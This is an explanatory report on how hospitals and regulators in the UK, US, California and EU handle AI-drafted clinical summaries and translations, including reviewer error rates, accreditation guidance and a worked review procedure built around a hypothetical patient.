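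A hospital could measure what its reviewers miss by planting test errors in AI drafts, as Biro and colleagues did in their simulation. It would need a fairly large number of them. If reviewers caught 6 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. If they caught 60 of 200, the range would narrow to about 24% to 37%. The system would also have to restore the correct text before anyone could use the document, and the London case shows how easily the wrong version can end up in a record. Regular tests might keep reviewers alert, but the Romanian survey, which linked encountering errors with checking more, is only weak evidence for that.

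Yesil recommends a safer form of audit, in which the hospital compares AI drafts with the versions that clinicians signed. Someone has to identify the errors in the drafts first, because the amount of editing is a poor measure of how many errors clinicians caught. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians correct names, doses and test details, but many of their edits just rearrange or shorten the text.

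A second reader helps most when the two readers miss different errors. If each independently misses two-thirds of the errors, together they miss two-thirds of two-thirds, or 44%. Two doctors who read the same fluent draft without opening the chart will tend to miss the same things, so the real gain would be smaller. The choice of reader matters too. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the best reviewer working alone noticed more than three times as many omissions as the weakest.

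A second reviewer with a different source of information could catch more errors than another doctor reading the same draft. When Mrs. Tran arrives on the ward, the nurse can ask her through an interpreter which medicines she takes and compare her answer with the summary. This takes a few minutes and can reveal the blood thinner even if nobody entered it in the chart.

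## What does the law require when AI writes notes and summaries?

Regulators mostly treat AI notes and summaries as paperwork and rely on clinicians to review them. They keep stricter rules for software that helps diagnose or treat patients. Sweden's regulator is stricter about notes and summaries, and a California law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, may cover some summaries.

The rules are usually stricter for software that recommends care than for software that only repeats the record. A summary that says Mrs. Tran "fell at home and hit her head, takes a blood thinner" repeats her chart, while one that says "takes a blood thinner, so repeat the head scan in six hours" recommends a test. A tool designed to add such advice would be a medical device in Britain and might be one in the United States. A summary that omits the blood thinner still falls under the lighter rules because it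 recommends nothing, even though a doctor who reads it may see no reason for a second scan.

Laws on translation and on telling patients about AI apply separately, whether or not a tool is a medical device.

### How the UK regulator draws the line

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Its guidance of July 29, 2026, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, explains which AI scribes count as devices. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, and the MHRA looks for that intention in the labels, instructions and advertising. A tool does not become a device because a hospital uses it or because the text it writes has clinical value.

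Of the MHRA's nine examples, the closest to a handoff is software that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record and recorded conversations, for a clinician to review and edit. The MHRA does not count this software as a medical device. It also does not count tools that transcribe or summarize a consultation, or that turn the conversation into entries for a medication list. An AI scribe becomes a device if it offers "generated insights" with suggested diagnoses, or if it files its own notes and orders tests without a clinician's review.

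In one example, a scribe does exactly what an ordinary summarizing tool does, but the manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". That claim alone makes it a medical device. A manufacturer cannot avoid regulation by adding the words "not for diagnosis" if its sales material implies a medical use. The MHRA ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk and expects manufacturers to first address known hazards, including hallucination, through design.

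Manufacturers of Class I devices, the lowest class, can declare that their own products meet the rules. An independent approved body must certify devices in Class IIa and above. A scribe would reach Class IIa if it gave decisive information for a diagnosis, such as by estimating the probability that a patient has a disease.

The boundary may discourage some useful safety features. The MHRA treats reminders about potentially missing data as administrative, so software could probably flag that Mrs. Tran's medication list is empty without counting as a medical device. It is less clear whether it could also flag that she has an irregular heartbeat but no anti-clotting drug on her list, because it would then be inferring that a treatment might be missing. This prompt would be more useful to the night nurse, but a company that added it might have to comply with the medical device rules.

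The same problem arises with illness severity, the first element of an I-PASS handoff. Software that copies the doctor's rating is only drafting, but if it works out its own rating from the chart, it is assessing the patient, and it would be hard to call that administrative.

A product's regulatory status can also change after a hospital has bought it. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reconsider that status every time they change the product. *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes how the MHRA's testing program used the scribe TORTUS, then a self-declared Class I device, to study how new functions and real-world use change a product's classification.

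The guidance creates no new duties. MHRA (2026) stressed in its announcement that the law had not changed and that clinicians remain responsible for verifying AI output before using it in patient care.

### What the NHS requires of tools that are not devices

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies two safety standards to AI scribes, whether or not they are medical devices. DCB0129 requires the supplier to produce a clinical safety case, a documented argument that the product is safe enough to use. DCB0160 requires the hospital or practice to do the same for its own use of the product. The hospital or practice appoints a clinical safety officer, keeps a log of hazards and plans how to monitor the tool.

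NHS England lists missing critical information among the hazards. For a discharge tool, a hospital might record the risk that a summary omits a blood thinner, who could be harmed, and how staff would find out. The hospital must also audit the documents the tool produces and make sure that users review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. NHS England tells hospitals to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer and to confirm that the product works for people with different accents. It warns that AI scribes may perform less well when someone speaks English as a second language, which is a risk for patients like Mrs. Tran if they try to manage without an interpreter.

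In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter to health service leaders that accompanied the MHRA's guidance, NHS England and the MHRA wrote that boards should assure themselves that staff validate AI output before relying on it, and that their organizations have considered automation bias. Contracts should let hospitals audit a product and manage changes to it, including the supplier's updates to the AI model. The letter does not specify what validation involves, so a doctor who rereads a discharge summary for plausibility and one who compares it with the chart could both claim to have validated it.

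NHS England also keeps a registry of scribe suppliers. It opened on January 16, 2026, with 19 companies, according to *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*, and has since grown to 30. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their evidence is complete. *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* makes the local organization responsible for all assurance. A listing therefore does not mean that anyone outside the company has measured how often its product omits something. Suppliers once needed Class I device registration to be listed, but NHS England now expects registration only where it applies.

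### Will the UK line move?

The MHRA's position may not last long. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body the MHRA set up a year earlier, published its 44 recommendations on September 10, 2026. The government accepted all of them on October 6, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), but it still has to turn them into law and guidance.

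The Commission found that manufacturers self-declare many AI products as Class I devices, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of their risks and benefits, and that some products may need more oversight before use. To address this, it recommends a clearer definition of a medical device and fines for manufacturers that break the rules. It also wants contracts to divide responsibilities so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports.

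The Commission also proposed that new AI models start under close supervision and receive fuller authorization based on their performance. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) also proposes continuous monitoring for as long as a device is in use. Both proposals concern medical devices, so they would help with plain summaries only if the new definition covered those summaries.

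England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, is also examining these tools. Its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) that it had recently opened an investigation into ambient voice technology in hospitals, where the safety implications are "not fully understood".

### The FDA and decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed some software from the definition of a device, including certain clinical decision support. The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued in January. Decision support software stays outside device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

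- it does not process medical images, signals or patterns
- it uses medical information of the kind that clinicians normally exchange
- it offers the clinician recommendations or options, not a specific directive
- it lets the clinician review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software

Software that produces a plain summary will usually fall into the FDA's non-device category. Examples in the guidance include software that summarizes a radiologist's findings for a clinician to review, and summaries of patient data may also qualify, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. Citeline's *AI Clinical Summarization Tools Sit In 'Regulatory Grey Area', Experts Warn* also places summarization tools in this category. This is partly inference, because the law firm Frier Levitt points out that the guidance does not directly address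 clinical documentation assistants.

The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as a device. The FDA removed most of that wording in 2026, but Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* says the restriction remains, contrary to what some readers concluded, because several examples still count time-critical tools as devices. A summary that a ward doctor reads while planning tomorrow's drugs therefore carries less legal risk than one that an emergency doctor uses to decide within minutes whether Mrs. Tran needs a scan.

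The FDA now discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls this controversial because doctors routinely make urgent decisions and the FDA cites only a 2004 publication for its concern. Better evidence exists, including the 2023 experiment in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that other critics had attacked the 2022 guidance for adding conditions that are not in the statute.

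Regardless of the evidence on bias, the fourth criterion fits summaries badly. It lets a doctor question a recommendation, but she can't question what a summary leaves out. A tool could meet the criterion and still omit Mrs. Tran's blood thinner.

### The federal proposal on health record software

Another part of HHS, the health IT office (ASTP/ONC), certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but it lets products qualify for incentives in federal programs. The office's proposed HTI-5 rule would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven more.

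One change would abolish "model cards", which show clinicians how a developer designed, trained and tested an AI tool. The office argues that the cards have not been shown to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Another change would drop requirements for user-centered design, under which developers test their products with doctors and nurses. The text is confusing on this point. Leigh Burchell of Altera Digital Health, which makes medical record software, reads it to mean that companies must still do the testing but need not report the results.

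Public comment on HTI-5 closed in February 2026, and it was still a proposal in August, according to the office's page, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. If adopted as drafted, HTI-5 would remove 24 criteria on the day the office publishes the final rule and the others on January 1, 2027 (Holland & Knight, January 2026).

HealthDay (2026) reported disagreement over the plan. The scribe company Abridge broadly supports it as a "necessary modernization", and a consultant to digital health firms called federal regulation the biggest obstacle to innovation in the field. The trade group for record developers was divided. The American Hospital Association wants to keep the model cards because hospitals have struggled with AI tools whose workings they cannot see. The American College of Physicians warned that less clarity could undermine clinicians' trust and increase liability costs.

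Model cards and user testing could help a hospital choose a tool, though they would not stop software from omitting a blood thinner. A card might show that the developer never tested the tool on patients who spoke through interpreters, and a test with nurses might show that they read the medication list and skip the rest. Without the federal requirements, a hospital would have to get this information from the vendor, and a small hospital has little bargaining power with a company like Epic. Scribes sold separately from the record system get even less federal scrutiny. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at MedStar Health, told HealthDay that there is "currently no safeguard in place" to vet them at the federal level.

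### Does a plain summary fall under California's new laws?

Two California laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, could cover AI summaries. Both use the same definition of a clinical decision support system. AB 1979 applies when the output of such a system informs a patient's care. Hospitals, clinics and doctors must then take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent clinical judgment. They also may not let AI perform clinical functions reserved for licensed professionals, or let it direct unlicensed staff in performing them. Violations count as unprofessional conduct, which the Medical Board of California and other professional boards can punish.

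Holland & Knight quotes the definition as covering AI that produces "a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis that aids clinical decisionmaking" about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. A word-for-word transcript clearly falls outside this definition, but a plain summary of Mrs. Tran's stay is harder to classify.

A vendor would argue that each of the five nouns describes something new that the software adds, while a summary only repeats the chart. The vendor could also cite the exemption for administrative tools, but Holland & Knight's examples, scheduling and appointment reminders, are much further from patient care than a handoff is.

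The argument for including summaries starts with the word "analysis". Software that reduces several hundred sentences to one page has to assess which of them matter, and the next doctor uses the result to choose treatment. The definition also depends on what the software produces and whether that aids a decision, so the manufacturer's stated purpose matters less than it does in Britain. A 2014 report that the FDA draws on in its guidance gives this reading some support, because it includes "focused patient data reports and summaries" among decision support tools (Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026). But that report was describing a field, and it doesn't determine what a California statute means.

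A licensing board or court could decide either way on whether a summary that only condenses the chart is covered. One that rates how sick Mrs. Tran is or proposes follow-up would almost certainly be covered, because it contains an evaluation or a recommendation. Many handoff tools do some of both, so a hospital would be wise to treat them all as covered. Under AB 1979 that adds little burden, since hospitals already expect clinicians to think for themselves.

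Independent judgment does little to protect against omissions if the doctor sees only the summary. The duty would be meaningful only if "reasonable steps" included easy access to the chart and enough time to open it. It is unknown whether the boards will read the law that way.

SB 503 deals with bias and would require more work. Developers and users of decision support systems must make reasonable efforts to identify systems that carry a foreseeable risk of worse access, care or outcomes for people with a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. Developers must give hospitals documentation about the training data, performance and bias testing, and hospitals must monitor the systems' effects in use. A hospital could, for example, compare how often summaries omit medicines for patients who used an interpreter and those who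 did not. A large gap would suggest a problem that a reviewer looking at one summary at a time could not see.

The governor vetoed a related bill, AB 2575, which concerned clinicians who override these systems and the liability of the companies behind them.

### Europe's higher bar

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act contains the most explicit duties of human oversight, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical AI tool is generally high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. An AI scribe in Class IIa is therefore high-risk, but one in Class I is not high-risk on this ground because the manufacturer certifies it.

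Article 14 of the Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents.

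On Mrs. Tran's ward, a nurse who could read a summary but not correct it would lack the authority that Article 26 requires. A nurse who had never learned that summaries omit more than they invent would arguably lack the training it requires. Neither article requires anyone to compare each summary with the chart, but without some comparison, a hospital might struggle to show that it oversees omissions effectively.

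Whether these duties apply to scribes depends on device law, and authorities have not settled the question. Sweden's Medical Products Agency began inspecting scribes in early 2026. In a preliminary report on one company's scribe, it concluded that the product belonged in at least Class IIa, not Class I. The agency reasoned that clinicians use the finished note to make decisions later in care, even if they make none during the consultation. It also found that the scribe interprets and organizes clinical information, and that the company's own risk file listed delayed diagnosis as a possible harm.

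This account comes from Tandem Health, the inspected company, in *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe* (2026). The agency had not yet published its final report. Tandem Health admits a commercial interest. It gained Class IIa certification on May 21, 2026, so a strict rule would now burden its competitors more than itself.

The Swedish reasoning conflicts with the MHRA's. The MHRA accepts that a summary may be valuable for clinical decisions but does not regard that value as a medical purpose. The Swedish agency assigns the higher class mainly because the summary is later used in care. The two differ partly because Great Britain still classifies devices under rules from an older EU directive, while the EU now has a rule written specifically for software. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules, so the same scribe could be an unregulated drafting tool in Liverpool but need independent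 certification in Belfast.

Class IIa is a minimum. The EU rule requires higher classes where wrong output could lead to surgery, serious deterioration or death. The Swedish agency thought the scribe's errors did not reach that threshold. Leaving a blood thinner out of a handoff after a head injury might reach it, so a tool that writes emergency handoffs could face a stricter assessment than one that drafts clinic notes.

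Hospitals have time to prepare for the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI in medical devices. The rules were originally due to apply on August 2, 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU finalized in 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's proposal for that package gave August 2, 2028, as the latest date. Device makers lobbied for an exemption from the Act's direct requirements and did not get one. But the Commission can now limit those requirements where they overlap with device law, so the duties may change again before they apply.

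### Is light regulation justified?

Supporters of the British approach want hospitals to adopt low-risk tools quickly. A London study sponsored by NHS England covered more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine sites. Clinicians using an AI scribe spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. Emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift. These are large gains for a service with long waiting lists, but they don't measure the accuracy of the notes.

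The technology trade association techUK argues that most AI scribes are administrative and that scribes should not face the same requirements as software that reads medical images. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), it adds that hospitals can still insist on medical device status when they buy a scribe. That option is less useful to a small practice, which may lack the expertise to judge what the status means.

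The Royal College of Physicians objects that scribes do more than record. It calls them "inference machines" because they select what is important enough to include, and it considers a summary that informs treatment to be effectively decision support. *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* also warns that regulators could treat similar tools differently because of how companies market them. The MHRA's own example of two identical scribes, only one of which is a device, supports this concern. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed at the reliance on clinicians to judge products they aren't trained to assess.

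Some evidence supports the college's concern about omissions. HealthDay describes a comparison of 11 AI scribes for the Veterans Health Administration, in which the software wrote worse notes than people across five simulated scenarios. The researchers were particularly concerned about missing information because it could affect follow-up care.

The July guidance probably weakened protection less than its critics suggest. Under the previous NHS policy, suppliers needed only Class I status, which they could declare themselves, so no outside body had to check their products' accuracy. But device status brings legal duties to monitor a product after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Losing those duties matters for omissions, which a single ward can easily miss and which become visible only when someone collects reports from many wards.

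Independent certification would not find the missing drug in Mrs. Tran's summary either, but it could make manufacturers measure how often their tools omit such information before hospitals buy them. Tandem Health's certification shows that at least one scribe company could meet the stricter standard without leaving the market, though the company had begun preparing before the inspection.

The main weakness of the light approach is that it depends on review. The MHRA classes a drafting tool as low-risk partly because a clinician will check the draft, but physicians in the patient-message simulation missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. If reviewers miss that many errors on a ward, an omission by a drafting tool can do as much harm as a bad recommendation from a regulated device.

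### The rules compared

| Rule | Does it cover a plain AI summary? | Main duty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK device law in Great Britain | No, if the tool only drafts for a clinician to review | Manufacturers of devices must meet safety rules; from Class IIa, an approved body certifies the product | MHRA guidance dates from July 29, 2026; reform is under way |
| NHS England's rules on scribes | Yes, if a scribe writes it | Users approve output before use; suppliers and hospitals keep safety cases | In force in England |
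| FDA rules on decision support | Probably not, unless the decision is time-critical | For non-device software, clinicians must be able to review the basis for recommendations | Guidance dates from January 2026 |
| US health IT certification | Only as part of certified record software | Developers test with users and provide AI model cards | Proposal to drop these requirements was still pending in August 2026 |
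| California AB 1979 | Unclear; yes if it evaluates or recommends | Reasonable steps to ensure a licensed provider's independent judgment | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 503 | Same definition as AB 1979 | Developers and hospitals look for biased impacts and reduce them | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU device law | Yes for scribes, in the Swedish agency's view; authorities differ | An outside body certifies products in Class IIa and above | Swedish finding is preliminary |
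| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Only if the tool is a device that needs outside assessment | Trained people with authority to override the system oversee it | Duties for medical devices postponed beyond August 2027 |

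## What do hospitals and accreditors require beyond the law?

Accredited US hospitals must give the sender and receiver in a handoff a chance to talk, and must have a system for reporting errors. The main accreditor's advice on AI is voluntary and leaves each hospital to decide how a reviewer should check a translation or summary. Hospital pilots have mostly measured time saved and user satisfaction, not how many errors remain after review.

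### Can an AI summary meet the handoff standard on its own?

The current handoff standard is in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. They replaced an earlier set of safety goals without adding requirements, according to OR Manager (2025). The standard requires a hospital to follow a process for sharing information when a patient goes to another provider inside the hospital. The process must give the person passing on the information and the person receiving it a chance to discuss it.

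An AI summary alone therefore does not meet the standard. If the emergency department sends Mrs. Tran's summary to the ward and nobody there can reach the emergency nurse, the ward nurse has no opportunity to ask about blood thinners. A chat window that answers questions from the chart would probably not meet it either, because the software is not the person handing over the patient.

But the standard requires only an opportunity to talk. A hospital could send the AI summary with the emergency nurse's phone number and plausibly comply, even if the ward nurse never calls. I-PASS is stricter, because the receiver has to restate the main points. A nurse who reads a fluent summary that omits the patient's blood thinner has little reason to call, so a hospital that makes a routine conversation optional could make handoffs less safe while still complying.

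The standard covers only transfers inside the hospital. It does not apply to the discharge summary that goes to Mrs. Tran's family doctor.

### The voluntary guidance on AI

The Joint Commission wrote its AI guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. They released it on September 17, 2025, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. It is non-binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. It covers clinical documentation and patient communication, so it applies to both summaries and translations. The guidance has seven elements. The examples in the last column are inferred.

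| Element | What hospitals should do | Example for Mrs. Tran |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Put someone with technical expertise in charge and keep the board informed | The clinic decides who may approve a tool for consent forms |
| Privacy and transparency | Tell patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care | The interpreter explains that software drafted the Vietnamese form |
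| Data security and use | Encrypt data, restrict access and limit what vendors may do with it | The translation company may not reuse her form |
| Quality monitoring | Ask how the vendor tested the tool, then test it locally and regularly | The ward compares a sample of summaries with the charts |
| Reporting of safety events | Report events confidentially to an independent organization | Staff report the missing blood thinner even if a nurse noticed in time |
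| Risk and bias assessment | Check whether the tool works for the patients the hospital serves | The hospital compares errors for patients with and without interpreters |
| Education and training | Train users on the specific tool and its limits | Nurses learn that summaries omit more than they invent |

The advice on monitoring is the most relevant to summaries. Joint Commission and CHAI tell hospitals to consider how close a tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong if it performs poorly. Tools that inform clinical decisions need frequent checks, while those that only help with documentation need periodic ones. A handoff summary documents care and also informs the next clinician's decisions, so a hospital that classified it as documentation would probably check it too rarely. It is safer to base the frequency of checks on how the next clinician uses the summary.

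### Playbooks and certification

On May 27, 2026, CHAI (2026) published playbooks to help hospitals put the guidance into practice. They cover AI policy, organizational structures, resources, managing a tool over its lifetime, risk assessment, data, outside suppliers, and training with feedback. The supporting materials include worksheets, example policies and questionnaires. Hospitals need this help. In *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation to New York health centers, CHAI says that 72% of health systems use or are piloting AI and fewer than 30% have a formal framework for governing it.

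CHAI's risk tool rates a product on 11 patient-safety factors, such as the consequences of failure and the time available to intervene if the output is wrong. A summary that a clinician uses as part of a wider judgment rates as high risk for its closeness to the patient. On human oversight, a product rates as low risk if a relevant expert always reviews its output before anyone acts, medium if review is optional, and high if nobody reviews it.

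Under that rating, a hospital gets credit for having a review, no matter how many errors the review misses. A hospital could correct for this by rating oversight as low risk only after testing its reviewers with planted errors.

The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for organizations in early June 2026. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the five areas it assesses: governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency with training. The Joint Commission does not validate individual AI products and, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), does not judge whether a hospital uses them for appropriate purposes. If a certified hospital used AI to translate Mrs. Tran's consent form, she could not infer from the certification that the translation was accurate.

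Joint Commission officials told Healthcare Dive that hospitals need some kind of register of their AI products and must track changes to them. The officials deliberately left much else open. They considered prescribing who should sit on a governance committee but decided against it because one person at a small hospital may hold several roles. This flexibility makes certification realistic for small hospitals, but it also means that two certified hospitals may check their AI summaries in very different ways.

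Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certification. Its announcement describes formal governance, monitoring and role-specific training but gives no error rates for any tool.

### What hospitals do, and what they have measured

Hospitals have had to work out much of the detail themselves. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* describes a 2025 paper that found no federal guidance on the subject beyond the "high level" requirement for human review.

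Existing language policies may not help much with AI translation. Michigan Department of Health & Human Services' *Interpreter/Translator Services* (2025) requires state hospitals to provide interpreter or translation services when they obtain informed consent. Stanford Health Care's *Language Access* (2025) provides for regular evaluation of translators and a roster of clinicians who have passed an oral language test. That test would not qualify them to check a written consent form. The policy doesn't mention machine translation, though Stanford has a separate policy on translation services. Stanford reviews the language access policy every three years unless law or practice changes sooner, but an AI tool may change several times in that period.

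At **Children's Hospital Los Angeles**, where about 70% of patients speak Spanish, interpreters used to spend up to two hours translating the papers for one discharge. They now paste the English into software from Jaide Health and correct the Spanish draft, which takes 5 to 10 minutes, according to CHCF. In Jaide's own evaluation, based on the interpreters' feedback, more than 99% of the Spanish discharge summaries were "medically acceptable", and most edits concerned style.

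The time saved is so large that the review may be fairly light. In the study by Brewster and colleagues, correcting an AI draft took 42% as long as translating from scratch. At that rate, papers that took two hours to translate would take about 50 minutes to correct. Spanish drafts probably need less correction than the Armenian and Somali ones in that study, which could explain part of the difference. CHCF doesn't report how many errors remained after review.

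**Contra Costa Health** has a stricter written rule but has reported no results on time or accuracy. The county requires a person to check AI text in all direct communication with patients. In emergencies, clinicians have limited discretion, for example to share laboratory results when no interpreter is available. The health system has 11 full-time interpreters, and coverage is worst at night. Some patients arrive in labor or at the emergency department speaking languages that neither the staff nor LanguageLine can cover. For these patients, requiring human review may mean no written translation is available in time.

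**Guy's and St Thomas'** in London had clinicians check AI summaries against the underlying data. The summaries condensed what cancer patients had entered in an app, such as symptoms, medicines, temperature and diary entries, and were not handoff summaries. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues work for Careology, which makes the app. Nineteen participants rated the summaries from 1 to 5 and listed errors and omissions. Most ratings were 4 or 5.

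The low scores were more informative. Some raters reported dosing errors, but the team found that the AI had never received the medication data the raters expected to see. Other summaries seemed outdated because they did not state what period they covered. An LLM judge gave 103 summaries an average completeness score of 0.86 out of 1. Many of its low scores were for summaries that did not repeat the patient's name in every sentence, which the prompt required. A hospital that looked only at the average might have concluded that clinical facts were missing. Careology now shows the source data with each summary and planned a second test before launch.

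**Sentara Health**, a 12-hospital system in Virginia and North Carolina, measured use and workload. In summer 2026 it gave about 250 hospital case managers, who plan patients' care after discharge, an AI tool with citations linked to the chart. More than 90% use it regularly. The tool also searches records from other health systems, so it might find a blood thinner that Sentara's own notes do not mention. In an earlier outpatient pilot, the number of patients managed rose by nearly 20% between April and June, then fell back toward its old level when Sentara withdrew the tool. TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management* does not report how accurate the tool is or how often staff open the citations.

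### A review procedure for Mrs. Tran's documents

A complete procedure has to combine these requirements and practices with steps inferred from the evidence on errors and reviewers.

CHCF's hypothetical risk tiers require a human interpreter for informed consent. They place colonoscopy preparation instructions in the middle tier, where AI may write a draft and a person reviews it. But an error in the line about Mrs. Tran's blood thinner is as dangerous on a preparation sheet as on a consent form. The clinic should therefore choose each document's tier by its riskiest sentence rather than its title.

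**Reviewing the consent form.** The gastroenterologist types the line about Sunday's tablet, and the software drafts the Vietnamese translation. A qualified translator compares every sentence with the English, then checks the dates, doses, numbers and negatives a second time. If the translator finds "hold your blood thinner" in the English, they ask the doctor what it means. If anyone edits the form later, it goes back to the translator. The doctor then goes through the form with Mrs. Tran and an interpreter, and she repeats the date of her last tablet. Joint Commission standards already require staff to verify before the procedure that the signed consent form is available. Staff could check for the translator's approval at the same time.

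Before opening the AI draft of the handoff summary, the emergency nurse fills in a short checklist of essential facts, such as drugs that affect clotting, using the chart and her own observations of Mrs. Tran. She adds the changes that should prompt a call to the doctor. She then corrects the draft against her list and talks to the ward nurse, who restates the main points. The ward nurse later asks Mrs. Tran about her medicines through an interpreter. This review is much less thorough than a full comparison with the chart, which could take close to an hour, but it covers the omissions most likely to hurt Mrs. Tran that night.

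**Keeping a log.** For both documents, the hospital keeps the AI draft and the other review records already suggested for translations. It also records the tool's version and, for the summary, which notes the software read. Without the draft, nobody can later tell whether an error came from the software or a person.

**Working out of hours.** Consent for a planned procedure can wait until a translator is available. On the ward at night, staff can use a telephone interpreter and leaflets that a translator has already approved, such as one on the warning signs after a head injury. If an emergency forces them to use an unreviewed translation, they label it and have a translator check it as soon as possible. A nurse who has no time to check an AI summary should hand over from the chart and in conversation instead.

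The procedure also needs to cover routine difficulties. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts describes a case in which a provider and an interpreter tried several times to phone a patient about a normal scan. The provider then wrote to her using Google Translate, and the letter wrongly linked her symptoms to an infection and a brain mass. The hospital later tightened its policy on translation websites and apps. Staff would be less tempted to improvise if they could easily send a short letter to a translator.

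**Reporting errors.** The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to record AI errors in their existing incident systems, tell the vendor, and share anonymized details through a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects confidential reports. Accredited hospitals must already let staff report failures without risk of retaliation. The incident form should also have a field for whether AI wrote or translated the text. Without it, the hospital will struggle to find these cases later.

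**Suspending the tool.** CHAI advises hospitals to set criteria for withdrawing a tool but leaves the thresholds to them. A workable rule would be to suspend a tool if it is likely to repeat a serious error, such as translating "hold" as "keep" on every form, or if its error rate in samples exceeds a preset limit. Suspending it after any serious error would be too strict, since professional translators make such errors too. The hospital also needs people ready to take over. Interpreters in Los Angeles could complete only about four discharges a day without the software, so a sudden suspension there would leave many families waiting.

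| Step | Basis for the consent form | Basis for the handoff summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by risk | CHCF's tiers; using the riskiest sentence is inferred | CHAI's risk tool |
| Choose the reviewer | Federal translation rule | Inferred |
| Compare with the source | Inferred | Inferred |
| Talk it through | Federal interpreter rule; repeating the date is inferred | Joint Commission standard and I-PASS; asking the patient is inferred |
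| Keep a log | Tracking tool changes comes from the certification; the rest is inferred | Same |
| Work out of hours | Federal guidance on emergencies; the rest is inferred | Inferred |
| Report errors | Joint Commission and CHAI; the question about AI is inferred | Same |
| Suspend the tool | CHAI calls for criteria; the thresholds are inferred | Same |

### How many documents must a hospital check?

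Before launch, a hospital should test the tool on its own past records. The online guide *Evaluation and Monitoring* calls this local validation and warns that a vendor's results from other hospitals are no substitute, because patients and note-taking styles differ. The next stage is a silent test, in which the tool runs alongside normal work but users do not see its output. Reviewers could then compare its summaries with what the nurses handed over.

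After launch, the hospital can check a random sample. If a share p of documents contains a serious error, the chance of finding at least one such error in n documents is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the hospital needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If one document in 100 has a serious error, n is 299, assuming the auditor recognizes every error. An auditor who catches only one in three, as the physicians did in the patient-message simulation, needs about three times as many documents.

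| True rate of serious errors | Documents needed if the auditor catches every error | Documents needed if the auditor catches one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 179 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 898 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8,986 |

Auditing 299 short translations would take about 35 hours at the pace of Brewster's linguists, and auditing 299 summaries of long hospital records would take about 250 hours at 50 minutes each. Few hospitals could spare the staff time to look for errors as rare as one in 1,000 this way, yet at that rate a chain with 60,000 handoffs a day would have 60 serious errors among them. Finding the rarest errors therefore requires incident reports and pooled data from several hospitals.

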